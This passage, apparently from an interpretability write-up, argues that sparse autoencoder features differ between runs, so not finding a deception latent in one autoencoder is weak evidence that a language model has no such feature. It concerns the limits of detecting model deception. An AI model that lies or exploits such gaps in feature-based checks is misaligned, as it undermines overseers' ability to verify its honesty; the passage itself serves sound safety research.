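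Uniqueness and completeness matter more for claims about everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features could help to establish that it will never lie. Such a claim depends on the list including every relevant feature. Some latents with clear meanings turned up in only one run, so failing to find a deception latent in one autoencoder would be poor evidence that the model has no such feature.
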